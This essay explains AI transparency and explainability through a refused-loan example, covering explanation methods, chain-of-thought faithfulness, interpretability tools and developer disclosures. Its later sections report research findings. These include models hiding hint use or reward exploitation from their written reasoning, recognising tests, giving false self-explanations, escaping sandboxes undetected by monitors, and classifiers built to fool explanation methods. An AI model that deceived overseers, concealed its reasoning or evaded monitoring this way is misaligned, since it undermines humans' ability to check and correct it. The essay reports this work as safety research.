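# Transparency and explainability of AI models as routes to trust, reliability, fairness and accountability

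## What do transparency and explainability mean, and what are they for?

In artificial intelligence (AI), transparency means making information about a model, its development or the organisation behind it available to outsiders. Explainability is the degree to which someone can tell a person why a model produced a given output, in terms that person understands. Laws such as the European Union's AI Act impose duties of both kinds, and Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) describe transparency as the most widely cited principle in AI ethics in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*. Both are meant to make AI more reliable and fairer, help people trust it when they should, and make it easier to hold the companies behind it to account.

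### One refused loan

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a machine-learning model. The developers trained the model on the records of earlier borrowers to link income, age and home address to repayment, and it uses those links to estimate a new applicant's risk. A woman applies and the bank turns her down. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, used a case like this to sort the people involved with a model by role, and Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, used it to ask what each of them needs to know.

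The applicant wants to know why she was refused so that she can challenge a mistake or learn what she would have to change to be approved. The clerk who typed in her details needs to know much less, mainly what each field means and which number to pass on. The manager responsible for the decision needs to know when to rely on the score and when to overrule it. The bank's engineers need to see the intermediate calculations to fix a fault. A regulator cares more about applicants as a whole than about this one, and about whether the system complies with privacy, discrimination and fraud law. An academic researcher is also interested in the pattern across applicants but has none of the regulator's powers, and so depends on what the bank publishes or lets outsiders test. Earlier borrowers may not know that their records were used to train the model.

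A rival lender would also want details that could save it the cost of building its own model, such as which inputs predict default best and how the bank cleaned its data. Much of what helps the researcher would help the rival too. Smith and colleagues list competitive advantage and intellectual property among companies' reasons for withholding details. The bank may claim the scoring formula as a trade secret, which is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect.

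The applicant's interests can also conflict with the bank's. She would like to know how to lower her risk score, but Tomsett and colleagues note that the lender may fear she will game it. Whether that fear is justified depends on which input she changes. Paying off a debt makes her a safer borrower, but rearranging her accounts the week before applying improves her score without reducing her risk.

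Some transparency mainly benefits the party that discloses the information. Weller (2017), in *Transparency*, classifies kinds of transparency by who benefits. Some kinds benefit the deployer, for example when an explanation leads a user towards some action. (The deployer is the organisation that uses a model on others, and the developer is the one that builds it; a bank can be both.) Weller regards most kinds as good for society if the explanations are faithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what caused the model's output. A deployer can use an unfaithful explanation to make an unfair model look fair, which critics call fairwashing.

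These audiences may differ more in what information reaches them than in what they value. Smith and colleagues asked 250 ordinary users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 policymakers to rate thirteen kinds of openness, from source citations to independent audits. Every group rated all thirteen as important, but only 28% of users said that current practice reflects their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. Only 32% of users knew of model cards, the documents that developers publish with a model to state its intended uses, test results and limits, compared with 76% of builders. The sample was not random, and the team found many of the policymakers through its own contacts, so the exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain. Users' needs also depended on the task, which makes a person's role only a rough guide to what they need to know. For a low-stakes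 question, 12% of users put a statement of the system's limits among their three most useful features, compared with 44% for a health question.

### What openness can be about

In the case of the refused loan, the bank could be open about the model's design, including which inputs it takes, how it combines them, its code and its weights (the numbers set during training). It could be open about how the model was developed, including where the training records came from, what tests the developers ran and what they did about the failures. Or it could be open about how it uses the model, including where it sets the cut-off, whether staff may overrule the score and how many refusals it reverses on appeal.

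Companies do treat design and development as separate matters. In the five firms that *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) covers, all five worried about whether their own developers could see into the systems, and four had also acted to make the development process visible, for instance through documentation and audits. (An audit is an examination of a model or organisation against stated criteria by someone other than those who built it.)

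Practice is easier to overlook, but it may matter most to the applicant. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, examined an AI recruitment tool that a municipality was considering. They argue that a rejected candidate who asks why is asking about the whole process, including the criteria, the competition and the people who made the decision, and that inspecting the algorithm alone could not answer the question. Similarly, the loan model might rank every applicant correctly, and the bank might still refuse this one because it had tightened its cut-off that month.

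Explainability is separate from how much the bank discloses. The bank could publish all its code without explaining her refusal, because the code of a learned model mostly describes how to train and run it, and the difference between her refusal and her neighbour's approval lies in the weights. It could also explain the refusal without revealing any code, by telling her that it would have approved the loan if her monthly payments on other debts had been 200 euros lower. This is a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the input would have changed the decision. It would usually also be post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces it after the model has given its output. The bank could avoid needing a post-hoc explanation by using an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation, like a table of points that a clerk adds up by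 hand.

Researchers disagree about how true an explanation has to be. In *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, Besold and Uckelman (2018) require a reason to bear on the question and leave the hearer better able to act, but it need only approximate the truth. A correct remark about wavelengths does not explain why a car is red to someone who has never heard of them. Brännström and colleagues put truth first, because an explanation that does not match the underlying process cannot deliver the benefits people want from it, such as a chance to contest the decision. That seems the better priority for the loan applicant. She does not need the full calculation, but an approximate reason that names the wrong factor would lead her to fix the wrong thing.

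### Where opacity comes from

In 2016, Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity that later writers have often returned to. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or state. The second is readers' lack of technical skill, since reading code is specialist work. The third is the scale of learned models, which optimise over so many dimensions at once that their workings do not match the way people reason.

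Disclosure removes secrecy, more or less by definition. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, gives the example of COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Any trained reviewer could assess its statistical model, but trade-secret protection prevents them from seeing it. Lack of skill is harder to address, because even after disclosure someone has to explain the model to people without the training to understand it. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) proposes better public education and independent experts to advise the people affected.

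Disclosure alone does little to make a model understandable when the obstacle is its scale. The best evidence is that developers usually have every parameter value yet, as Zednik observes, are often the first to call for more explanation. Part of their difficulty is that what a network has learned often doesn't correspond to individual weights, so they can't find it by reading a list of weights. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) similarly argues that even full access to a language model with hundreds of billions of parameters may not show what led to a specific output. The proposed remedies are simpler models, which may be less accurate, and explanation methods. Besold and Uckelman think explanation methods can help with opacity caused by scale or a lack of technical skill, but not by secrecy.

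Opacity therefore depends on who is trying to understand the system. Zednik borrows a definition from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, on which a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all the elements that matter for explaining what it does. The bank's model can be opaque to the applicant because it is secret and to the bank's engineers because of its scale. A court order to publish the model would help the applicant understand it no better than the engineers do.

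Rost adds further sources, and disclosure cannot fix two of them. Some of the most capable models can detect that they are being evaluated and behave differently, so an evaluator with the weights and the training logs may still not know what the model will do in ordinary use. Where a company writes its own safety rules, runs the tests and interprets the results, publishing more documents does not create an outside judge. The scheme rests on one analyst's reading of six cases, and Rost offers it as a set of hypotheses. The point about the missing judge does not depend on a special theory of AI, though, and would also apply to a bank that assessed its own compliance.

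### Trust and what should earn it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* begins by distinguishing trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is the property of deserving trust. People can easily trust those who don't deserve it or distrust those who do. The philosopher Onora O'Neill's *What makes a Good Auditor?* cites the professionals who handed billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and the parents who refused a measles vaccine because they wrongly thought it riskier than the disease. On this view, the practical aim is "placing trust in the trustworthy, refusing it to the untrustworthy", and a rise in trust is not an achievement by itself.

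Appropriate reliance on an AI model means following its advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance means following the advice when it is wrong. A loan officer who trusts a model completely and accepts every score may be using it badly, because that includes any scores that are wrong.

One can fairly ask whether anyone can trust a model at all. Philosophers commonly separate trust from mere reliance by saying that we can be betrayed by someone we trust, but only disappointed by an alarm clock we rely on. In *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) go further and deny that trustworthiness is a property a system acquires by meeting standards. They see trust as a relationship between people that AI mediates, and argue that communities with experience of surveillance or discrimination may be rational to distrust a system that has passed every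 check. This is a stronger objection to relying on certificates than to asking whether the model is usually right and whether the bank behaves decently. The applicant has good reason to want both answers before she trusts anyone.

Reliability means that a model does its job correctly and consistently, in real use as well as in tests. Researchers disagree about how closely it is tied to transparency. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two conferences on AI and society, found a tension between those who base trustworthiness on being able to see inside a system and those who base it on demonstrated performance, regardless of how the system works internally.

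Fairness, in its usual technical sense, is a comparison between groups. Ferrara (2026) gives two standard measures in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*. For a bank's lending decisions, statistical parity requires equal approval rates across groups. Equalised odds requires equal error rates, which means the bank approves the same share of each group's members who would repay, and likewise for those who would default. Deleting race from the data guarantees neither, because an input such as a postcode can act as a proxy for it. Even a model with equal approval rates can favour a group on one input and penalise it on another, so that the two effects cancel out. This is one reason to want explanations of a model's decisions as well as its approval rates.

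Accountability is an obligation to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Rost takes three conditions for accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens: the judging body has information about the conduct, can demand a justification, and can impose a penalty. Transparency meets only the first condition.

### From disclosure to changed conduct

Every argument for openness assumes a chain of four steps: someone releases information, someone able to use it understands it, that person can act on it, and the developer or deployer changes its conduct as a result. In the loan example, the chain holds if the bank tells the applicant that an unpaid debt counted against her, she sees that the debt belongs to someone with a similar name and appeals, and the bank corrects her file and fixes the matching process that caused the error.

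Any of these steps can fail. The bank may refuse to tell her anything, or may have nothing to tell. If it bought its scoring tool from a vendor, or built it on a foundation model (a large general-purpose model on which companies build many products), another firm may hold the facts she needs, or nobody may have recorded them. She may also get an answer she cannot use. O'Neill regards this failure as very common in institutions, where people make "patently false assumptions" about the public's capacity to handle difficult information.

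She may also understand fully but have no way to act. Brännström and colleagues cite the legal scholar Margot Kaminski for the idea that what transparency should reveal depends on the rights it is meant to support. For example, people need to see errors to use a right to correct them, and they need to see the factors in a decision to use a right against discrimination. But seeing the errors is of little use to someone with no right to correct them. The bank may also change the one decision without changing the model, so the next applicant with an unlucky name is refused too.

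The benefits of transparency and explainability depend on different people using the information. Reliability depends largely on engineers and testers who can find faults, and fairness on people who can see many cases, which an individual applicant cannot. Trust depends more directly on users, who can stop relying on a model when they learn that it is often wrong, even if the developer does nothing.

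A bank may also improve its practices before anyone reads its disclosures, because it expects people to read them. O'Neill counts such incentives among the main ways accountability works. But they depend on the same four links. A bank has little reason to change in advance if it is sure that nobody will understand what it publishes, or that nobody who understands it can act against the bank.

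## How is a model's decision explained, and is the explanation true?

A bank that wants to explain its refusals can start with an interpretable model. Lenders have long used scorecards, which are tables of points that let a clerk see where an applicant lost points and exactly how a different answer would have changed the result. Short decision trees and lists of if-then rules work in much the same way. Other models typically need a second model to explain them.

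A scorecard's arithmetic produces the score, so a description of that arithmetic is faithful unless someone misreports it. When the explanation comes from a second model, it may not be true, because the second model has its own assumptions and can misrepresent the model it is meant to explain.

### One score and three explanations

Suppose the bank's model uses only late payments and debt. An applicant with no late payments and low debt scores 600. Late payments alone lower the score to 560, high debt alone to 570, and both together to 510. The woman whose loan the bank refused has both problems, so she scores 510, below the pass mark of 550.

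Late payments alone lower her score by 40 points and high debt alone lowers it by 30, but together they lower it by 90. The extra 20 points come from the combination, and there is no more reason to attribute them to one problem than to the other. Explanation methods differ largely in how they treat those 20 points. An example with only four possible scores does not need an explanation method, but it lets a reader check every answer by hand, which is impossible with hundreds of inputs.

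Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) in 2016. It describes how a model behaves on applications similar to one applicant's, not how the whole model behaves. The software makes many altered copies of her application, runs each through the model and records the scores. It then fits a simple formula to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, with the copies most like the original counting more. It presents the formula's weights as the explanation.

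Suppose the software gives the applicant's own case full weight, each of the two copies with one problem removed half weight, and the copy with both removed a quarter. The best-fitting sum starts at 608.9 and subtracts 53.3 points for late payments and 43.3 for debt. This puts her score at about 512, two points above the model's score. Giving her own case more weight relative to the copies moves the deductions towards 60 and 50, the points she would gain by fixing each problem alone. With equal weights, the deductions are 50 and 40. Someone has to choose how much less weight to give copies that differ more from her case, and the model does not determine that choice. With more inputs, the software also draws its copies at random, so two runs on the same applicant can give different explanations.

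Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee took another route in 2017 with SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). They borrowed a rule that the economist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The inputs join one at a time, each gets credit for the change in the score when it joins, and the method averages that credit over every possible order. For input i the formula is

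φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the score when only the inputs in S take the applicant's values. The last bracket is the change in score when i is added to S, and the fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

Two inputs can join in two orders. If late payments join first, they lower the score by 40 points, from 600 to 560, and debt then lowers it by 50, to 510. If debt joins first, it lowers the score by 30 and late payments then lower it by 60. The averages are −50 for late payments and −40 for debt, which add up to the 90-point drop. The rule therefore gives each input half of the 20 points that depend on the order.

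Shapley proved that only this rule meets a short list of conditions. The shares must add up to the total, members who contribute equally must get equal shares, a member who changes nothing must get nothing, and a member's share in two combined games must equal the sum of their shares in each. Much of the method's appeal comes from this proof, but the proof is about dividing a total fairly, which may not be what an applicant is asking about.

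The values also depend on the choice of reference case, which is easy to miss. A credit model cannot run with the debt left blank, so v(S) uses stand-in values from the reference case for any missing inputs. The figures above compare the woman with someone who has no late payments and low debt, and they would change if she were compared with someone else.

| Reference case | Reference score | Late payments | High debt |
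|---|---|---|---|
| No late payments, low debt | 600 | −50 | −40 |
| No late payments, high debt | 570 | −60 | 0 |
| Late payments, low debt | 560 | 0 | −50 |
| Average applicant, if all four types are equally common | 560 | −27.5 | −22.5 |

Every row is correct. Debt contributes nothing in the second row because the person in the comparison has the same debt. So a statement that debt contributed −40 is incomplete unless the bank says who the comparison is with. Calculating the values exactly also takes a lot of computation, because 30 inputs have more than a billion subsets. Software therefore estimates the values from a sample, or uses shortcuts that work only for certain kinds of model.

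Counterfactual explanations, which Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed for automated decisions in 2017, identify the smallest change to an application that would have produced a different decision. They don't divide the blame among its features. The applicant here has two candidate changes. She would have scored 570 without the late payments and 560 with low debt. Both scores clear the pass mark of 550, so removing either problem reverses the refusal.

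She could not have worked that out from the Shapley values. Adding back the 40 points for debt suggests a score of exactly 550, but the model would give her 560. The values also don't depend on the pass mark. If the bank raised it to 565, only removing the late payments would be enough, and at 580 neither change would be enough by itself, but the Shapley values would stay at −50 and −40. The counterfactual shows what would have been enough, but not how much each problem weighed or whether something else in her file had raised the score.

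Counterfactual explanations also involve choices. Finding the smallest change that would reverse a decision requires a way to compare a change in debt with a change in payment history, and many different changes would usually reverse a real model's decision. A loan applicant can pay down a debt but cannot undo a late payment, so the answer about debt is more useful to her. That answer holds only for the model the bank used that day. If the bank retrains the model before she reapplies, she may pay off the debt and still be refused.

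### How these explanations go wrong

A counterfactual is the easiest of the three to test, because anyone with access can make the change and run the model again. No single rerun can confirm a set of weights from LIME or SHAP, so researchers alter the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and check whether the output moves more than when they alter others. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested methods that highlight the parts of an image a network supposedly relied on. They erased what the network had learned by scrambling its weights. Some methods still produced nearly the same highlights, so those highlights depended more on the image than on the network.

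LIME and common versions of SHAP also run the model on applicants who could not exist. Mixing one person's age with another's credit history can produce a 20-year-old with 30 years of repayments. The training records contained nobody like that, so the model's score is close to arbitrary, but the explanation still uses that score.

An explanation that is true of the model can still mislead a reader who takes it as a claim about the world. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, observe that post-hoc methods generally do not describe causal relationships. For example, a faithful explanation might show that the model subtracts 30 points for a recent change of address. That would not show that moving makes people default, or that staying put would make this applicant a safer borrower.

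These errors are unintentional, but a developer can also mislead on purpose. In 2020 Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues showed that someone could build a classifier that discriminated by race and still get innocuous explanations for it from LIME and SHAP. In general, post-hoc explanations can be made to hide what a model relies on, and an outsider who sees the explanation but not the model or its record of decisions may be unable to tell. This is the technical basis of the worry about fairwashing, and it makes an innocuous explanation from an interested party weak evidence that the model is fair.

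### Rudin's case for simple models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks lenders and courts should not use models that need a second model to explain them. Her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful to the original model. If it were, it would be equivalent to that model, and the user would not need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model for 90% of applicants is wrong about the other 10%, and an applicant cannot tell which group she is in.

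Many people accept that risk because they believe that complicated models predict better. Rudin calls this a myth for data that comes in tables with meaningful columns, such as income or number of prior convictions. She argues that when outcomes are noisy, so many different models fit the data about equally well that at least one of them is probably simple. On records from Broward County in Florida, a short list of rules predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a secret program that some American courts use. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The organisers of a 2018 competition sponsored by the credit-scoring company FICO asked for black-box models with explanations, but Rudin's team submitted an interpretable model that was about as accurate.

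Simple models also have limits. The short list of rules treats young men more harshly than young women. It helps that anyone can see this, but that doesn't make the rules fair. A simple type of model can also be too large to follow, such as a scorecard with 400 lines.

The main reply to Rudin is that interpretable models are not available for every task. Her argument about the number of good models gives a reason to expect a simple one but does not guarantee it. The argument is weakest where individual inputs mean little on their own, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a letter. The reply is not decisive even for images, since Rudin's group has built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored examples. It is much stronger for language, because nobody has built a points table that can summarise a loan file or write software. Amirian, Dale and colleagues (2025)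 note in *Building Trustworthy AI for Materials Discovery* that most large non-linear models, including the transformers behind language models, give up interpretability for performance.

Rudin's argument seems strong enough to shift the burden of proof in loan scoring. A bank that prefers a complicated model should have to show that it predicts meaningfully better than the best interpretable model a competent team could build. A company that deploys a language model has no interpretable alternative, so it has to rely for explanations on what the model writes or what researchers can find inside it.

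### Reasoning that a language model writes down

Many language models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. There is more reason to expect this text to be faithful than an explanation requested afterwards, because the model takes its earlier text as input for each new word. But the model also does a good deal of calculation between one word and the next, and not all of it has to appear in the text.

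In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer. Some hints were innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, and others were improper, such as a note that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly caused the change, so the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Overall, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. For the unauthorised access hint, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Reasoning that left out the hint was on average longer than reasoning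 that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

In a further experiment, the team trained models in settings where flawed scoring rewarded a wrong answer. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six settings their output mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

However, a model can easily use a hint without writing out its reasoning, which limits how widely the result applies. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that the situation is different for tasks too hard for a model to do without written reasoning. In their experiments, models given such tasks could hide their intentions from a monitor (a second system that reads the reasoning) only with substantial help, such as detailed instructions from people. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several companies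 and institutes, similarly described reading the reasoning for signs of intended misbehaviour as promising but imperfect, and warned that the opportunity to do so might be fragile.

By December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, had reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems were weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the researchers gave models mathematics problems and allowed no written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes,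 while the limit for the earlier models tested was about 6 minutes. If written reasoning is trustworthy mainly when a model cannot do a task without it, then it is now trustworthy on a narrower range of tasks.

AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but had trouble keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. The models were following instructions, so the test does not measure how often they leave things out unprompted.

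Another of the institute's experiments gives some idea of how well overseers can monitor models without reading their reasoning. AISI asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but holds that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

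### Asking the model to explain itself

People who want to know why a chatbot gave an answer usually ask it. The model generates its explanation as new text, the same way it generates any other reply, and the explanation may reflect how people typically explain such answers more than the calculation that produced the answer.

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false explanation of how it added 36 and 59. They traced the computation and found that one pathway approximated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When the team asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding the ones, carrying the one and adding the tens.

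Models have some access to their own workings. In another 2025 experiment, Lindsey inserted a pattern representing a known concept into a model's internal activity and asked whether the model noticed anything. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Luck doesn't explain that rate, but it is still far too low for anyone to rely on what a model says about why it did something.

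### Translating internal activity into text

The remaining option is to examine the model's internal workings. A language model turns each word it processes into long lists of numbers, called activations, and interpretability researchers try to work out what these represent. For several years the leading approach was to break activations down into thousands of simpler components and trace how those affect one another. Lindsey and colleagues found the two addition pathways this way. The work is slow, and they reported that their tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

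In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that produces ordinary sentences instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, make two further copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a description z. The other, the reconstructor R, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for reducing the average of ‖h − R(z)‖², the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt version. The team reports success as the fraction of variance explained:

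FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − R(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8. The idea is that a description from which one can rebuild the activation must contain much of the same information.

The team points out that this objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable, so they looked for other evidence. When Claude Opus 4.6 completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description to mention a mouse, converted the difference into activations and fed that back into the model. About half the time, the couplet's ending changed to match. An early version of the model also answered some English prompts in Russian or other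 languages. The descriptions mentioned the language well before the model switched to it, which suggested that training had taught the model to guess users' native languages. The team then searched the training data and found faulty examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

Some findings concern things the model's written output left out. In one test, the team rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and a separate tracing method agreed. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that on 26% of problems in a standard programming set, the descriptions suggested that the model recognised it was being tested. In ordinary use by customers who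 had agreed to share their data, the figure was below 1%. Nobody can directly check what a model recognises, but the measure fell when researchers made the tests more realistic, as it should if it tracks whether the model recognises a test.

Anthropic also designed an auditing game in which it trained a small model to have a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, and had automated auditors try to find the motive. Auditors with the new tool and no access to the training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts. Without the tool, they succeeded in under 3%, even with other interpretability methods. The tool was a large improvement, but auditors using it still failed at least 85% of the time.

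The main weakness is that the descriptions contain many false statements. Researchers can check claims about the text the model was reading. For Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about the text's general theme were true, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims that recur over several neighbouring words are more likely to be true, so they look for repeated themes and try to confirm them by other means. Researchers cannot check claims about the model's reasoning in the same way, and those claims may have a different error rate.

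Before the main training, the verbaliser is normally trained on summaries that Claude writes of what a model might be attending to. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an outside test using a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, replaced these summaries with deliberate nonsense. The resulting system scored 0.68 on reconstruction, almost the same as the 0.70 of a normally trained one, although 99.3% of its statements about the text were implausible. In the normally trained system, the share of plausible statements fell from 21% to 7.6% over the main training. One likely reason is that reconstruction depends mostly on a few accurate words about the last word of the passage, so the rest of the description can be wrong with little effect on the score.

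More encouragingly, when the testers had Claude add a sentence about destroying Carthage to every practice summary, training removed it completely within 100 steps. The test also used a small model and limited training data, and Anthropic's system for Opus 4.6 made far more true statements despite a lower reconstruction score. But that last comparison supports the critics' central point that the score used to train these tools does not measure whether the descriptions are true. The language-switching case is more convincing than any score because the description led people to a faulty dataset they could inspect.

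Two leading laboratories have scaled back their interpretability goals. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to solving practical safety problems directly. Anthropic's team followed on 3 December 2026. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a move away from trying to fully understand a network's mechanisms and towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a network has proved difficult, but translating its internal workings into text has gone better. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such translation tools in its products, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

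The change is partly because written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. For now, developers depend most on the written reasoning, though their own tests show that it leaves out more of what the model does than it used to.

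## What do developers disclose about their models?

Many of the tests described so far require a model's weights or training records, so outsiders cannot repeat them and mostly depend on the documents the developer publishes alongside the model. Researchers designed the first of these documents for single datasets and fairly small models, and companies now write much longer ones for systems trained on a large part of the public internet.

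### Datasheets, cards and forms

A datasheet accompanies a dataset, just as a specification sheet accompanies an electronic component. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the idea in 2018. The people who assembled the data answer a fixed list of questions about what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and which uses it suits. *The Why and How of Dataset Creation* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2024) sets out the opening questions, which cover the dataset's purpose, the team that created it and who funded it.

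Datasheets are mainly for people considering training a model on a dataset. A datasheet for a bank's loan records might show that they cover only approved applicants. That would warn engineers that the training data doesn't show how refused applicants would have repaid. Writing a datasheet can also help its writers. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024) suggests that the process may lead practitioners to make different decisions, which could happen even if no outsider reads the result.

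Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019. They wanted developers to break test results down by group, so a card for the bank's model would give separate error rates for women and men. A single overall figure could hide a difference between the two rates. Developers usually publish model cards openly, mainly for engineers choosing a model.

Many cards fall well short of that design. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed more than 32,000 cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers filled in the section on training most often, and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often. Deployers most need to know a model's limitations and test results. Smith and colleagues cite an audit of this size as evidence that information in model cards is often lacking and uneven. Anyone can post a model on the site, though,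 so the audit is a poor guide to what the largest companies disclose.

Those companies publish a longer document, the system card, with each major release. It covers the model and the safeguards around it.

The *Model Documentation Form* has a narrower readership. It is part of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign as a way of complying with the AI Act. According to the technology news site The Decoder, developers use the form to record a model's architecture, design, training methods, data sources and energy consumption. They must offer the relevant items to companies that build products on the model, even if those companies don't ask. The EU's AI Office and national authorities must request the items they need and state a legal basis and a purpose. The public doesn't receive the form, although the code encourages developers to consider publishing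 some of the information and the Act separately requires a public summary of training data. If the bank built a customer-service assistant on such a model, it would receive part of the form, but its customers would not.

### What a system card contains

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) is typical of recent system cards. The section on the model's data and training follows a safety overview, starting on page 6 and ending by page 7. Almost all of the next 60 or so pages cover tests of the finished model.

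The early tests cover whether the model refuses harmful requests, and whether people can get around its rules with specially written prompts or instructions hidden in material it reads. Shorter sections cover health advice and false statements. Pages 20 to 43 cover alignment, or whether the model behaves as OpenAI intends. OpenAI checked, for example, whether the model deceives users about its coding work, how it behaves when its search tool is broken, and whether it acts differently when it is being evaluated. Another 28 pages cover how well a monitor can follow what the model is doing. Outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, contributed a few pages of these results. Assessments of dangerous capabilities follow.

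OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) puts those capabilities nearer the front. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models "Critical" for cybersecurity, a rating that a company would not publish just to advertise a product.

Developers disclose little about what went into the model. A page or so is too short to cover the sources, licences, languages and selection choices that a datasheet would. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has the same gap, although it runs to 319 pages according to the commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*. The article *Behold Mythos!* lists the number of parameters, the architecture, the training data and the training methods as undisclosed.

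Developers can also change a card after people have read it. Anthropic corrected one card two days after publishing it, fixing figures that named the wrong model and an error in the description of one result. It listed the corrections at the front, so readers can at least tell which version an earlier critic used.

Each company also chooses which tests to report and how, so the cards are hard to compare. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) says companies should first ask who will use a disclosure and for what decision. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which publishes recommendations on the subject, and Allison-Hope consults for it.

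### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have tried to make such comparisons possible by scoring large developers on how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover the inputs to a model, such as data, human labour and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its size, abilities and risks; and 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules. To earn the point for licensed data, for example, a company has to name its five largest sources.

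Companies earn points for disclosure, not for good conduct. A company that revealed very low pay for its data workers would still earn the point. If a company lacks a piece of information, it can also earn the point by naming the supplier that has it. A company usually earns the point if it explains that a contract forbids disclosure.

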